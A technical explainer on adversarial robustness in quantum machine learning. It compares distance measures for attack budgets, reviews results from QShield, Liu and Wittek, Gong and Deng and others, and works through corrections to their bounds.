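Two attacks with the same ε can change the quantum state by different amounts. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* reports that, at ε = 0.204, attacks on the classical features reduced accuracy by 4 percent and changes to the rotation angles reduced it by 1 percent, and concludes that classical attacks are the greater threat. But ε is in units of the data for the first attack and in units of angle for the second. Rotating one qubit by 0.204 radians changes the state by a trace distance of at most T = 0.10, while the effect of the feature change depends on the encoding. Comparing the attacks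 would require the trace distance that each one produced.

The most careful comparison is in *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which added a small simulated quantum circuit to a standard image network and compared this hybrid with the same network alone. The attacks had l_∞ budgets of 32/255 on MNIST, 8/255 on medical scans and 2/255 on CIFAR10. With attacks at their default settings, the hybrid looked more robust in 94 of 96 comparisons.

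They then ran 30 attacks designed for the hybrid, which used more steps and accounted for its random outputs. On MNIST, the hybrid's advantage in robust accuracy shrank from 7–14 percentage points under a ten-step attack to 1–4 points. On CIFAR10, it kept an average advantage of 7.2 points.

The quantum circuit did not make the hybrid more robust. The circuit's output did not depend on the image, because the step that fed data into it erased the information. The hybrid also added random noise to its input images, and a purely classical network trained with the same noise was about equally robust. Over five training runs on CIFAR10, the hybrid beat the plain network by 5.2 points and the noise-trained one by only 0.5, well within the margin of error. Adversarial training helped the classical network far more, putting it 42 points ahead of the hybrid.

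Azimi and colleagues also attached a second circuit, which did receive information about the image, to an adversarially trained network. At the standard CIFAR10 budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 45.8 percent with the quantum circuit, 45.5 percent with a classical substitute and 44.9 percent with neither. Switching the quantum circuit off after training barely changed robust accuracy, which was then 45.9 percent, so the network was not using the circuit's output.

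The *QShield* figures for quantum and classical models can be compared with each other because the images, budgets and training were the same and both kinds of model faced strong attacks. The 8/255 results can also be roughly compared with other classical results at that budget. None of these l_∞ figures can be compared with the robust accuracies of Guan and colleagues or VeriQR, because those budgets limit changes to the quantum state.

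### A checklist for reading a robustness figure

1. **Distance.** Find out what the budget limits: pixels, rotation angles or the state itself. For a state, check whether the distance is between inputs or outputs, since the output distance can be much smaller.
2. **Convention.** Convert infidelities and trace norms to T before comparing them. For pixels, check whether the scale runs to 1 or 255.
3. **Attacker.** Note whether the attacker may use mixed states, pure states or only encoded data, and whether the attack used the model's own gradients or came from another model.
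4. **Copies.** A certificate from hardware should state the number of copies and the chance of error, and whether the budget applies to each copy or to the whole batch.
5. **Lower or upper bound.** A certified radius is a lower bound, and the distance to an adversarial example is an upper bound. Accuracy under attack is also an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

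## Whether larger quantum classifiers are easier to fool, and how the distance changes the answer

Liu and Wittek argued that quantum classifiers become easier to fool as they grow. They proved that for randomly chosen inputs, the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification shrinks as the dimension N increases, and N doubles with every added qubit. In trace distance, the robustness radius for n qubits shrinks as 2^(−n/2). Later papers give the rate as 2^−n because of an error. The decrease is still exponential, but the result applies to random states and not necessarily to the states that encode images.

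### Concentration of measure

A plane through the centre of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions cuts the sphere in half. The squares of the d coordinates of a random point on it sum to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d, including the one that gives the point's distance from the plane. The median distance is 0.5 in three dimensions but 0.024 in 784 dimensions, where nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the plane.

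This is an example of concentration of measure. It also holds for curved boundaries, because among all regions that cover half the sphere, the half-sphere has the smallest share of points within a given distance of it. In the spaces considered here, if a region has at least half the total probability, the share of points farther than ε from it is at most C exp(−cε²N), for some positive constants C and c.

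The quantum argument derives from a classical one by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody. As Liao and colleagues summarise it, if a classifier mislabels a fixed share of a space such as a sphere, most inputs are within a distance of order 1/√N of a mislabelled one. For points on a sphere, the result concerns the l_2 norm.

### Liu and Wittek's theorem

Liu and Wittek choose inputs at random from all pure states by applying a uniformly random unitary matrix U (the matrix of a noiseless circuit) to a fixed starting state. Physicists call the result a Haar-random state.

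Their theorem measures the distance between two unitaries U and V, not between two states. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt norm ‖U − V‖₂, which can be as large as 2√N. Let μ be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and R the largest share that the user will accept being within the attacker's reach of a misclassified input. The attacker's budget ε must then satisfy

ε² < (4/N) ln[2/(μ(1 − R))].

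The proof enlarges the set of misclassified unitaries in two steps:

1. Add everything within ε₁ of the set, with ε₁ just large enough for the enlarged set to contain more than half of all unitaries.
2. Add everything within a further ε₂. By concentration of measure, the set now contains nearly all of them.

The total distance is ε₁ + ε₂, but the formula above adds the squares of the two distances. Liao and colleagues give a version that adds the distances themselves:

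ε ≤ √(4/N) × [√ln(√2/μ) + √ln(√2/(1 − R))].

This raises the limit by a factor of at most √2 and doesn't change how the limit depends on N. If a ten-qubit classifier misclassifies 1 percent of unitaries, more than half of all unitaries are within 0.20 of a misclassified one, although two unitaries can be as far as 64 apart.

The theorem requires only that the classifier makes some mistakes, which Liu and Wittek consider almost certain for any classifier that learns from examples.

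### Testing the translation into trace distance

Liao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for prediction-change risk, then translate it into trace distance. In the convention used here, their result is that if at most a share 1 − γ of random states have a differently labelled state within T, then

T ≤ (2/N) × [√ln(2√2/η) + √ln(2√2/γ)],

where η is the smallest share of states that any label leaves to the others. For a classifier that divides the states equally between two labels, this puts the median robustness radius at no more than 5.3/N.

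We can check this by calculating the radius exactly for a noiseless classifier with two equally common labels. It measures whether the state lies in a particular subspace of dimension N/2. For a random pure state, the probability p of the first label is the sum of the squared magnitudes of N/2 of the state's N amplitudes. This probability has mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√(N + 1)).

The robustness radius of such a state is exactly |p − ½|. The margin bound shows that it can't be smaller, and an attacker can reach the boundary at that distance by moving straight towards it, as in the earlier one-qubit example. The median is 0.67 standard deviations, or about 0.34/√N:

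| Qubits | Published limit on the median radius | Exact median radius | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0105 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.0000050 | 0.00033 | 0.0051 |
| 30 | 0.0000000049 | 0.000010 | 0.00016 |

The exact median is twice the published limit at ten qubits and 65 times the limit at 20, so the limit can't be right. Each added qubit divides the radius by √2, not by 2. The limit is still wrong if attacks use only pure states, because pure and mixed attacks need almost the same trace distance when p is close to ½.

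### Where the error comes from

The mistake is in Appendix C of Liu and Wittek's preprint, which converts distances between unitaries into distances between states. If U and V turn the starting state into |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩, the appendix claims that

‖U − V‖₂² ≥ 2N(1 − |⟨ψ|φ⟩|).

The left side equals 2N minus a sum of N terms, one for each basis state. Liu and Wittek first replace this sum with N times its largest term, which is valid. They then replace the largest term with the one for the starting state. That term may be smaller, and then the inequality points the wrong way.

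For a counterexample, let V be U followed by a rotation through an angle θ in a single plane that contains |ψ⟩. The rotation doesn't change vectors perpendicular to that plane, so ‖U − V‖₂² is 4(1 − cos θ) for every N. The claimed inequality would make it at least 2N(1 − cos θ), which is false whenever N > 2. The factor N would be correct if the attacker had to rotate every basis state by the same angle, but changing one input requires rotating only that input.

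The correct, simpler translation is T ≤ ‖U − V‖₂. When the starting state is a basis state, the change in the state vector is one column of U − V, so its length is at most ‖U − V‖₂. The trace distance T between two pure states is at most the l_2 distance between their vectors, and the inequality follows. The limit on the median radius then becomes 5.3/√N, as in the last column of the table. This is about 16 times the exact value at every size, so the limit is loose but shrinks at the right rate.

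Liao and colleagues take the faulty inequality from the proof of "Theorem 3" in the journal version of Liu and Wittek's paper, which suggests that the error was not corrected before publication. West and colleagues repeated the 2^−n figure in their 2023 review. *Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* also repeats it, although its own calculation of the classifier's average squared output implies 2^(−n/2).

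The correction also reduces the number of copies needed to check a supplier's states. Liu and Wittek consider a scenario in which Alice estimates the fidelity of the copies that Bob delivers, and they conclude that she needs on the order of N⁴ copies to rule out a dangerous perturbation. With the correct translation, the same method needs on the order of N². For ten qubits, a 1 percent error rate, R = 0.5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, their formula gives about 150 billion copies and the corrected one about 150,000. If Alice can directly test whether each copy is the state she ordered, on the order of N copies are enough to catch a pure-state attack of this size. All of these numbers grow exponentially with the number of qubits, so Liu and Wittek's warning that security checks could cancel an exponential quantum speed-up still holds for random inputs.

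### Random states are hard to classify even without an attacker

A random state is easy to attack because its two labels are almost equally likely, which also makes it hard to label. At the median gap for ten qubits, the classifier needs about 9,000 copies of the state for the difference between a label's probability and ½ to reach two standard errors. For 20 qubits, it needs about 9 million. A classifier that labels its inputs confidently from a few hundred copies can't be working with typical random states.

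Random noise is also much less dangerous to these states than a deliberate attack. Liu and Wittek note that the nearest misclassified states may be so rare that a perturbation in a random direction would never hit them, and they leave the comparison for future work. For the balanced classifier above, if a random state moves a trace distance T in a random direction, the outputs before and after have a correlation of about 1 − T². At T = 0.1, this flips about 4.5 percent of the labels, whether the classifier has 10 qubits or 20. At 10 qubits, an attacker who chooses the direction can flip practically all of them with the same distance, because 0.1 is more than six standard deviations of p.

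The radius shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, which is not always a good measure of the size of the data. Amplitude encoding fits a 784-pixel image into ten qubits, so the dimension N is close to the number of pixels, and a radius of order 1/√N shrinks no faster than the classical l_2 distance for points on a sphere. With angle encoding, the same image needs 784 qubits and N is 2^784. But angle-encoded images are a vanishingly small part of the state space, and we can infer little about them from random states.

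Liao and colleagues try to apply their theorem to a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s. They could put every state that doesn't encode a 0 or a 1 into a third class, but that class would then contain practically all states, so η would be 0 and the theorem would give no limit. They could instead divide the whole state space equally between "0" and "1". The theorem would then apply, but it would describe the risk to a random state, not to one that encodes a digit.

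West and colleagues also point out that encoded data need not show concentration of measure. Quantum phases of matter are a similar case, since the ground states being classified come from a family with only a few adjustable parameters.

### Data from a smooth generator

To study more realistic inputs, Liao and colleagues use an argument that Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues developed for classical classifiers. Suppose a generative model produces images from a random vector z with independent standard normal entries, and a quantum circuit then encodes each image using angle encoding.

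The vectors z also show concentration of measure. If no label covers more than half of the distribution, at least half of the vectors are within an l_2 distance of 1.36 of one that leads to a different label. This distance stays the same however many entries z has, while the typical length of z grows with the number of entries and is 10 for 100 entries. If the generator is smooth, a small change in z causes a limited change in the image and therefore in the encoded state. The largest trace distance that a change of 1.36 in z can cause is therefore an upper limit on the median robustness radius.

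Liao and colleagues conclude that robustness falls only as 1/√n. To get this scaling, they assume that a fixed change in z produces a fixed total change in brightness, measured in l_1, however many pixels the image has. If that total is 0.8 and is spread evenly across the pixels, as in an earlier example, T falls from 0.31 with 16 pixels to 0.045 with 784.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result:

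- **It does not guarantee robustness.** The theorem gives an upper limit on the radius, and a particular classifier may be far below it. Liao and colleagues note that for some advanced neural networks, the measured l_2 robustness is 10 to 100 times smaller than the corresponding classical limit.
- **The limit itself may not fall as 1/√n.** That rate requires the change to be spread over the pixels. If the generator can put the whole 0.8 into one pixel, T stays at 0.95 for an image of any size. The proof shows that the upper limit is at least of order 1/√n, not that it is at most that.

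The result does show that concentration of measure in z does not necessarily make encoded images exponentially vulnerable. The same upper limit holds for attackers who can use any state, since they can do everything an attacker restricted to images can.

### The answer depends on the distance

The assumption of a fixed l_1 change is also doubtful for ordinary photographs. If we photograph the same two scenes at a higher resolution, the average difference per pixel stays about the same, so the l_1 distance grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Suppose the nearest image with another label differs from the original by 0.05 in every pixel:

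| Distance to the nearest image with another label | 16 pixels | 256 pixels | 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| l_2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| l_1 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 39.2 |
| T, angle encoding | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.996 |
| T, amplitude encoding | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last row is for a uniform grey image at 0.5 with half the pixels raised and half lowered.

These classifiers look equally robust at every size when measured in l_∞, but the larger ones look more robust in l_2, l_1, or trace distance with angle encoding. If the total change in l_1 is fixed, as Liao and colleagues assume, the larger ones look less robust in l_∞, l_2 and trace distance. A claim that larger classifiers are easier to fool therefore needs to state both the distance and what stays the same as the classifiers grow.

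The table covers only attackers who must use encoded images. An attacker who can use any state may need a much smaller T.

### One attack for many classifiers

Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, ask whether one altered input can fool several classifiers at once. They extend Liu and Wittek's theorem to k classifiers. If μ is the smallest of their error rates, a share R of random inputs is vulnerable when

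ε² ≥ (4/N) ln[2k/(μ(1 − R))],

where ε is again the distance between unitaries. Because k is inside the logarithm, extra classifiers add little. For ten qubits, μ = 0.01 and R = 0.5, the formula gives a budget of 0.153 for one classifier and 0.178 for eight.

However, Gong and Deng count an input as vulnerable if, for each classifier, some misclassified input is within ε of it. That misclassified input can differ between classifiers, so the theorem does not prove that a single altered input fools all k of them. If two classifiers never misclassify the same state, no state can fool both, but under the theorem most inputs still count as vulnerable.

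In simulations, they trained eight quantum classifiers of different designs on 16×16 images of digits, amplitude-encoded in eight qubits, and found altered images of a 1 and a 9 that all eight misclassified with high confidence. People can still read the digits easily. The fidelity between the clean and altered states was about 96 percent, which means T = 0.2, or 0.28 if they used the unsquared definition of fidelity.

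For comparison, random eight-qubit states have a median radius of about 0.02 for a balanced classifier. The comparison is rough because Gong and Deng looked for confident mistakes by eight classifiers rather than the smallest change that fools one. Still, these images are not evidence that real data is as fragile as random states.

The tests also covered ground states of the Ising model, a chain of interacting spins in a magnetic field. At a perturbation strength of 0.18, 37 percent of the test states could be altered to fool all three classifiers in a group. An attacker who knew only one of the three did noticeably worse but still succeeded on some states.

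### One perturbation for many inputs

Gong and Deng also ask whether an attacker can apply the same change to every input. If the change is a fixed unitary, applying it to a random state gives another random state, so the share of misclassified states stays the same. For 1,000 random inputs, the observed error rate will be within about 4.3 percentage points of the original rate with 95 percent probability, provided the attacker chose the unitary before seeing the inputs.

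This guarantee is limited because it compares each prediction with the true label of the altered state. A unitary that swaps the two halves of the state space could change every prediction without increasing the error rate, if it also changes every true label. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who designs the unitary for a particular set of inputs. Gong and Deng did this by adding a trainable layer in front of the classifier. On the Ising ground states, accuracy fell quickly to about 50 percent and stayed there. On digits, one unitary fooled a classifier on both a 1 and a 9, but it had to reduce the fidelity to about 78 percent, or T = 0.47 under the squared definition of fidelity.

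The same theorem includes a second claim, that the expected error rate of any quantum classifier, averaged over all possible true labellings, approaches 100 percent as the dimension grows. For ten qubits, two labels and ten training examples, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.8 percent. This can't be correct, because swapping the two labels on every state outside the training set would produce a classifier that is right 99.8 percent of the time, and the claim applies to that classifier too.

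### Guarantees for weak, local and universal attacks

*Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* looks for conditions under which a large classifier is safe. It considers weak changes to the whole input, local changes to a few qubits, and universal changes that are the same for every input.

For weak changes, the guarantee covers all quantum classifiers and depends on y, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. By the margin bound, the label is safe if T is below |y|/2. Combining this with the earlier conversion formulas gives a sufficient condition on the l_∞ budget ε for an image of d pixels:

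- **Angle encoding:** ε < |y|/(π√d), which becomes stricter as the image grows.
- **Amplitude encoding:** ε < r|y|/2, where r is the root-mean-square brightness of the image. The number of pixels doesn't matter.

These conditions cover the worst change within the budget, so they also cover random noise of the same strength. They are useful only if |y| is reasonably large. For random states, |y| is typically about 1/√N, so the guarantee shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. A large classifier therefore has to keep its outputs well away from a tie on the data it will see, and high dimension does not prevent this.

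Protection against local changes depends on how far the circuit spreads information, a process called scrambling. Suppose a shallow 20-qubit circuit measures one qubit, and only five input qubits can influence the result. An attacker who changes the other 15 can move the state by the maximum trace distance, T = 1, without affecting the label.

We can also calculate the effect of a local change on random inputs. Let A be the matrix of the measured quantity, traced back through the circuit to the input, with the value +1 for one label and −1 for the other. Let W be the attacker's unitary. For a balanced, noiseless classifier, the correlation between the outputs before and after the attack is

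C = Tr(A W†AW)/N.

If W doesn't affect the measured quantity, C is 1 and no label changes. At C = 0.99, about 4.5 percent of the labels change. If the circuit scrambles strongly, C can be close to 0, and about half of the labels change. The number of qubits affects this fraction only through C, because the typical output and the typical change in it shrink together as N grows.

The guarantee against universal attacks requires the opposite kind of circuit, one that is strongly chaotic, so a classifier can't get the full benefit of both guarantees. The paper describes the operational meaning of its theorem on universal attacks as unclear, so the theorem doesn't prove that a chaotic classifier is safe in practice.

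Analyses of this kind often assume random inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) does so for circuits split into parts, where an attacker can insert extra gates between the parts. It calls this an unrealistic simplification of the data and warns that assuming random inputs may make quantum classifiers look more vulnerable than they are.

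## When another distance is the better choice

Trace distance measures how well the best possible measurement can tell two states apart when given one copy. Defenders often have many copies, and some classifiers read only a few qubits, so another distance can describe an attack better.

### Fidelity and the number of copies

Guan and colleagues argue that fidelity suits quantum classifiers better than trace distance because classifiers use many copies of their input. Trace distance determines the best chance of telling two states apart when only one copy is available, and they hold that fidelity does the same when copies are unlimited.

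We can test this on three changes that all have T = 0.1:

- **Rotation:** one pure state becomes another. The infidelity is 0.01.
- **Mixing error:** sign-flip noise turns |+⟩ into (0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5). The infidelity is 0.1.
- **Change of bias:** a noisy qubit that reads 0 with probability 0.55 now does so with probability 0.45. Both density matrices are diagonal, and the infidelity is 0.01.

The table gives the number of copies that the best test needs if the clean and altered states are equally likely:

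| Chance of error allowed | Rotation | Change of bias | Mixing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 166 | about 270 | 22 |
| 1% | 322 | about 540 | 38 |
| One in a million | 1,237 | about 2,200 | 125 |

The figures for the rotation come from an exact formula for pure states in *An invitation to the sample complexity of quantum hypothesis testing* (Cheng, Datta and colleagues, 2024). If e is the allowed chance of error, the number of copies needed is ln[1/(4e(1 − e))]/(−ln F), rounded up.

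Detecting the mixing error takes about a tenth as many copies as detecting the rotation, as expected from their infidelities. Trace distance does not reflect this difference at all. But fidelity does not predict the number of copies exactly, since the rotation and the change of bias have the same infidelity but need numbers of copies that differ by a factor of nearly two.

The exact rate is the quantum Chernoff bound, which Audenaert, Calsamiglia and colleagues (2007), in *The Quantum Chernoff Bound*, established. With M copies, the chance of error falls roughly as e^(−ξM), where

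ξ = −ln Q and Q = min Tr(ρ^s σ^(1−s)) over s between 0 and 1.

The matrix ρ^s is ρ with each eigenvalue raised to the power s. The trace is a convex function of s, so a simple search finds its minimum. If either state is pure, ξ equals −ln F. The value of ξ is 0.0101 for the rotation, 0.0050 for the change of bias and 0.105 for the mixing error.

For any two states, the bounds of Cheng and colleagues imply that ξ lies between −½ ln F and −ln F. Fidelity therefore determines the number of copies to within about a factor of two when the allowed error is small. Trace distance determines it much less precisely, through the inequality of Audenaert and colleagues:

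1 − Q ≤ T ≤ √(1 − Q²).

In an appendix, Guan and colleagues compare how many copies are needed to distinguish two states with an error of about e^(−100) when their infidelity is 0.01 and when their trace distance is 0.01. They give a range of 10,051 to one million copies for the trace distance, but their calculation reverses an inequality and uses the trace norm in place of the trace distance. The correct range is about 10,000 to two million, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 for the infidelity, so the correction strengthens their case.

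The order of two changes by trace distance can reverse when a second copy of the state is available. A rotation with T = 0.12 is easier to detect from one copy than a mixing error with T = 0.10. With two copies, the trace distance is 0.169 for the rotation and 0.19 for the mixing error, so the mixing error is easier to detect.

A defender can benefit from this by measuring each copy separately, rather than all of them jointly, and combining the results on an ordinary computer. Cheng and colleagues show that this approach needs at most about twice the minimum number of copies.

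All of this concerns how easily a defender can detect a change, not what the change does to the label. More copies let a classifier estimate its outcome probabilities more precisely but don't change them. Suppose a two-label classifier gives a pure clean state its correct label with probability 0.52. A rotation with T = 0.1 can reduce this to 0.42. A mixing error with the same T leaves nine tenths of the clean state in place, so it can't reduce the probability below 0.468. Near the decision boundary, the rotation can lower the probability about twice as much as the mixing error, even though its infidelity is ten times smaller.

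Infidelity also violates the triangle inequality. Two successive rotations in the same direction, each with an infidelity of 0.01, have a combined infidelity of nearly 0.04. The Bures distance, √(2(1 − √F)), satisfies the inequality and depends only on the fidelity F.

If both states are pure, T = √(1 − F), so trace distance and fidelity rank all changes identically and only the budget's numerical value differs. The choice matters when one of the states is mixed. Guan and Ying still called fidelity the standard metric in 2026, and it is the natural unit for comparing a budget with the figures hardware teams report. Trace distance is the better choice for a guarantee about labels against an attacker who may use mixed states.

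### Hilbert–Schmidt and other Schatten norms

The Hilbert–Schmidt norm is much easier to estimate than trace distance for general mixed states, but it can be tiny for states that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first of ten qubits is 0 in ρ and 1 in σ, while the other nine are completely random in both. Reading the first qubit identifies the state every time, so T = 1. Each state is uniform over its own half of the N = 1024 basis states, so the eigenvalues of ρ − σ are all 2/N or −2/N. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm is therefore 2/√N, or 0.0625.

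Two orthogonal pure states are no easier to tell apart than ρ and σ, but their Hilbert–Schmidt distance is √2. A Hilbert–Schmidt budget of 0.1 would limit an attacker to small changes to a pure state, but would allow them to replace ρ with σ entirely.

The Hilbert–Schmidt norm can also grow during processing. If a circuit discards the nine random qubits, the norm between the two states rises from 0.0625 to 1.414. A small value at the input therefore guarantees little about the output. The norm is still useful for bounding T when the states have low rank.

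Georgiou, Jose and Simeone (2024), in *Adversarial Quantum Machine Learning*, study adversarial training when the attacker has a Schatten p-norm budget of ε. They bound the generalisation gap under attack. With K equally common classes and m training examples, the attacker adds at most

- 2ε√(K/m) to the usual bound for p = 1, where T is at most ε/2
- N times as much for p = ∞, where ε limits the largest absolute eigenvalue of the change

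The factor N reflects how much more change the second budget allows. For ten qubits, a Schatten ∞-norm budget of 0.002 is enough to replace ρ with σ in the example above.

These results hold only for very noisy states and very small budgets. Every eigenvalue of every encoded state must be at least a positive number Δ, and ε can be at most 2Δ for p = 1 or Δ for p = ∞. The attacker can then make the most damaging change to any input without producing a negative eigenvalue. The damage depends only on the measurement and the label, so a modest training set is enough to estimate it. But the N eigenvalues of a state sum to 1, so Δ can be at most 1/N. For ten qubits and p = 1, this limits T to about 0.001. The condition also excludes pure encoded states, because they have eigenvalues equal to zero.

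Georgiou and colleagues also prove a bound without this condition, but its extra term doesn't vanish as the training set grows. For p = 1, that term is at least ε√(2N), which is about 9 for ten qubits and T = 0.1, even though an error probability cannot exceed 1. Trace distance gives a far better bound, because an attacker can raise the error probability on any input by at most T, so the attack adds at most 0.1 to the usual bound.

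Their simulation used a single noisy qubit with a fixed measurement and budgets of ε = 0.08 and 0.12. The gap shrank towards zero with more data in both cases. They take Δ to be 0.05 and say that the smaller budget meets the condition. But under their noise model the smallest eigenvalue is 0.025, so neither budget meets it. The gap can evidently shrink outside the range the theorem covers.

They also consider a classifier trained against one attacker and tested against another. If the training attacker can reach every state that the test attacker can, the gap is no larger than when the stronger attacker is used for both training and testing. If the training attacker is weaker, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove. They therefore recommend training against the stronger attacker, although a small gap doesn't by itself mean a low error rate.

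### Distances that count altered qubits

Flipping one qubit of |0000000000⟩ gives T = 1, and so does flipping all ten. Trace distance also approaches its maximum when an attacker rotates many qubits slightly, as with the 784 angle-encoded pixels in an earlier example. On classical bit strings, by contrast, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ.

De Palma, Marvian and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantum Wasserstein Distance of Order 1*, extend the Hamming distance to quantum states. They call two states neighbouring if discarding one particular qubit makes them identical. Their distance, written W here, splits the difference between two states into steps that each affect one qubit in this sense:

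W(ρ,σ) = min ½(‖X_1‖₁ + … + ‖X_n‖₁).

The matrices X_i must add up to ρ − σ, and each X_i must become zero when qubit i is discarded. The name comes from the classical Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

For n qubits,

T ≤ W ≤ nT.

The lower bound follows from the triangle inequality for the trace norm. For the upper bound, De Palma and colleagues convert one state into the other through n steps, each costing at most T. If the qubits are independent in both states, W is simply the sum of the trace distances for the individual qubits:

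| Change | T | W |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten qubits flipped | 1 | 1 |
| All ten qubits flipped | 1 | 10 |
| 16 angle-encoded pixels, each changed by 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.26 |
| 784 angle-encoded pixels, each changed by 0.05 | 0.996 | 61.5 |

With angle encoding, W is the sum of sin(π|δ_i|/2) over the pixels. For small changes, this is close to (π/2)‖δ‖₁, so W is roughly proportional to the l_1 norm of the change to the image, whereas T is roughly proportional to the l_2 norm until T approaches its maximum.

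De Palma and colleagues propose W for measuring the robustness of quantum machine learning. They point out that under basis encoding, flipping a single bit produces the maximum trace distance but a W distance of only 1. W suits data made of separate bits better than it suits brightness, because it counts changed bits without regard to their place value. With eight bits per pixel, raising the brightness from 127 to 128 gives a W distance of 8, while dropping it from 128 to 0 gives a distance of 1.

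A guarantee about labels requires one more fact about the classifier. Let ℓ be the largest difference in any label's probability between two neighbouring states. This is a Lipschitz constant, and no label's probability can change by more than ℓW. The label is therefore safe if

W < (p_A − p_B)/(2ℓ).

This bound helps when no single qubit has much influence. If ℓ = 1, it is weaker than the margin bound, because W is never smaller than T.

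Suppose a classifier picks one of its n qubits at random, measures it and returns the result as the label. Then ℓ = 1/n, and for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the label cannot change while W is below 0.4n. With 784 angle-encoded pixels, this certifies the label against changes of up to 0.26 in every pixel, compared with 0.0095 for the trace-distance certificate. A classifier that measures all the qubits and takes a majority vote doesn't get this benefit, because a single qubit can decide a close vote, which makes ℓ = 1.

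Averages of local quantities, such as the average magnetisation of a group of spins, are the physical counterpart of the first classifier. *Learning quantum many-body systems from a few copies* (2021) notes that these averages have small Lipschitz constants and that shallow local circuits cannot increase the constants much.

Deep circuits can greatly increase the quantum Wasserstein distance W. For example, a circuit that flips qubits 2 to n whenever qubit 1 is 1 leaves |00…0⟩ unchanged and turns |10…0⟩ into |11…1⟩, so W between the two states increases from 1 to n. Trace distance never grows in this way, and *Generalised quantum Stein's lemma more robust than ever* (2026) notes that even the classical version of W can. De Palma and colleagues show that, for qubits, W grows by a factor of at most 1.5 times the number of output qubits that one input qubit can influence. If that number is six,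 W grows by at most a factor of nine.

Computing W means solving a semidefinite program whose matrices double in dimension with each added qubit, as they do for the exact robustness radius. For independent qubits, summing the single-qubit trace distances avoids these large matrices.

Little work has yet used W to certify classifiers. The closest use may be in differential privacy, which *The Wasserstein distance of order 1 for quantum spin systems* (2022) lists among the applications of W.

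### Attacks on the device

If an attacker alters the circuit and leaves the input alone, the distance has to compare two channels. This is the case when Liu and Wittek's dishonest supplier, Bob, provides the classifier itself. The usual choice is the diamond norm. With the factor ½ used for trace distance, the resulting diamond distance between the intended channel E and the altered channel E′ is

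D(E,E′) = ½ max ‖(E ⊗ I)(ρ) − (E′ ⊗ I)(ρ)‖₁.

The maximum is over all joint states ρ of the input and a second system that the channels do not act on. De Palma and colleagues define the norm without the factor of ½, so the norm of a difference between two channels can be as large as 2.

The second system matters because an input can be entangled with it. For example, suppose one channel replaces any qubit with a completely random one, and another applies one of the three standard flips (X, Y and Z) at random. For a qubit on its own, the outputs of the two channels are at most T = 0.167 apart. If the qubit is maximally entangled with another, the distance between the joint outputs rises to 0.25. The second system is therefore essential for measuring an attack on one gate inside a circuit, where the gate's qubits may be entangled with the rest, but unnecessary for an attack on a whole classifier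 that receives unentangled inputs.

A diamond distance of D means that no label's probability changes by more than D on any input. These distances also add up along a circuit, so 50 altered gates with D = 0.001 each cause a total change of at most 0.05. If an attacker alters both the state and the circuit, the label is safe as long as

T + D < (p_A − p_B)/2.

Gate fidelities can make such an attack look much smaller than it is. If an attacker makes a gate rotate a qubit by an extra 0.1 radians, the gate's infidelity averaged over all pure inputs is only 0.0017, but D for the worst input is 0.05.

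The diamond distance is strict because it depends on the worst input, but this is appropriate when the supplier is hostile. Bob could supply a circuit that labels every basis state correctly except one, which it always mislabels. D would then be 1. Tests on random inputs would almost certainly miss the fault, but anyone who knew that input could exploit it.

*Quantum Wasserstein distance between unitary operations* (2023) extends the Wasserstein distance from quantum states to noiseless circuits, providing an alternative that accounts for how many qubits a change affects.

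### Classifiers and detectors that read only a few qubits

Trace distance allows for every possible measurement, including joint measurements of all the qubits. If we know a classifier can use only some of these, we can instead take the largest difference in outcome probability over that smaller set. This distance is never larger than the trace distance.

The simplest case is a classifier whose output depends on only a few input qubits. We discard the others and calculate the trace distance between the states that remain. In the earlier example, 784 angle-encoded pixels each change by 0.05. The trace distance is 0.996 for the whole image but 0.17 for any five pixels. If only five pixels can influence the label, a certified radius of 0.4 covers this attack. It also covers a change of 0.118 in every pixel, about twelve times the limit that the full trace distance gives.

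W doesn't help with this classifier. One of the five qubits might have a large effect on the label, so ℓ can be close to 1, and W still counts changes to the 779 pixels that the classifier ignores.

Restricting the measurements is riskier when they belong to a detector. The 20-qubit states (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 and (|00…0⟩ − |11…1⟩)/√2 are orthogonal, so T = 1, but they become identical if we discard any one qubit. A defender who checks only 19 of the qubits cannot detect that an attacker has replaced one state with the other, while a classifier that acts on all 20 might label them differently. We therefore need to consider the measurements available to the detector when judging whether an attack will go unnoticed, and those available to the classifier when judging whether it can change the label.

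W has a similar limitation, since it can be large for two states that no measurement on a small group of qubits can tell apart. *Classical shadows meet quantum optimal mass transport* (2023) introduces a local version of W that is exponentially small for such states. This version suits classifiers built from local measurements, but it is a poor choice for topological phases, where local measurements may not reveal the relevant information.

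### Choosing a distance

| Situation | Distance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes the state, and the classifier could use any measurement | Trace distance | Limits the change in every label's probability |
| A defender checks many copies for tampering | Chernoff exponent ξ, or fidelity | Determines how many copies detection takes |
| Trace distance is too costly to estimate, and the states have low rank | Hilbert–Schmidt norm, converted to a bound on T | Easy to estimate, but unsafe as a budget for general mixed states |
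| The attacker changes many qubits slightly, and no single qubit has much influence on the label | Wasserstein distance W | Grows with the number of altered qubits instead of reaching a maximum of 1 |
| The attacker changes the circuit | Diamond distance | Covers every input, including entangled ones |
| The label depends on a few known qubits | Trace distance after discarding the other qubits | Ignores changes that cannot affect the label |
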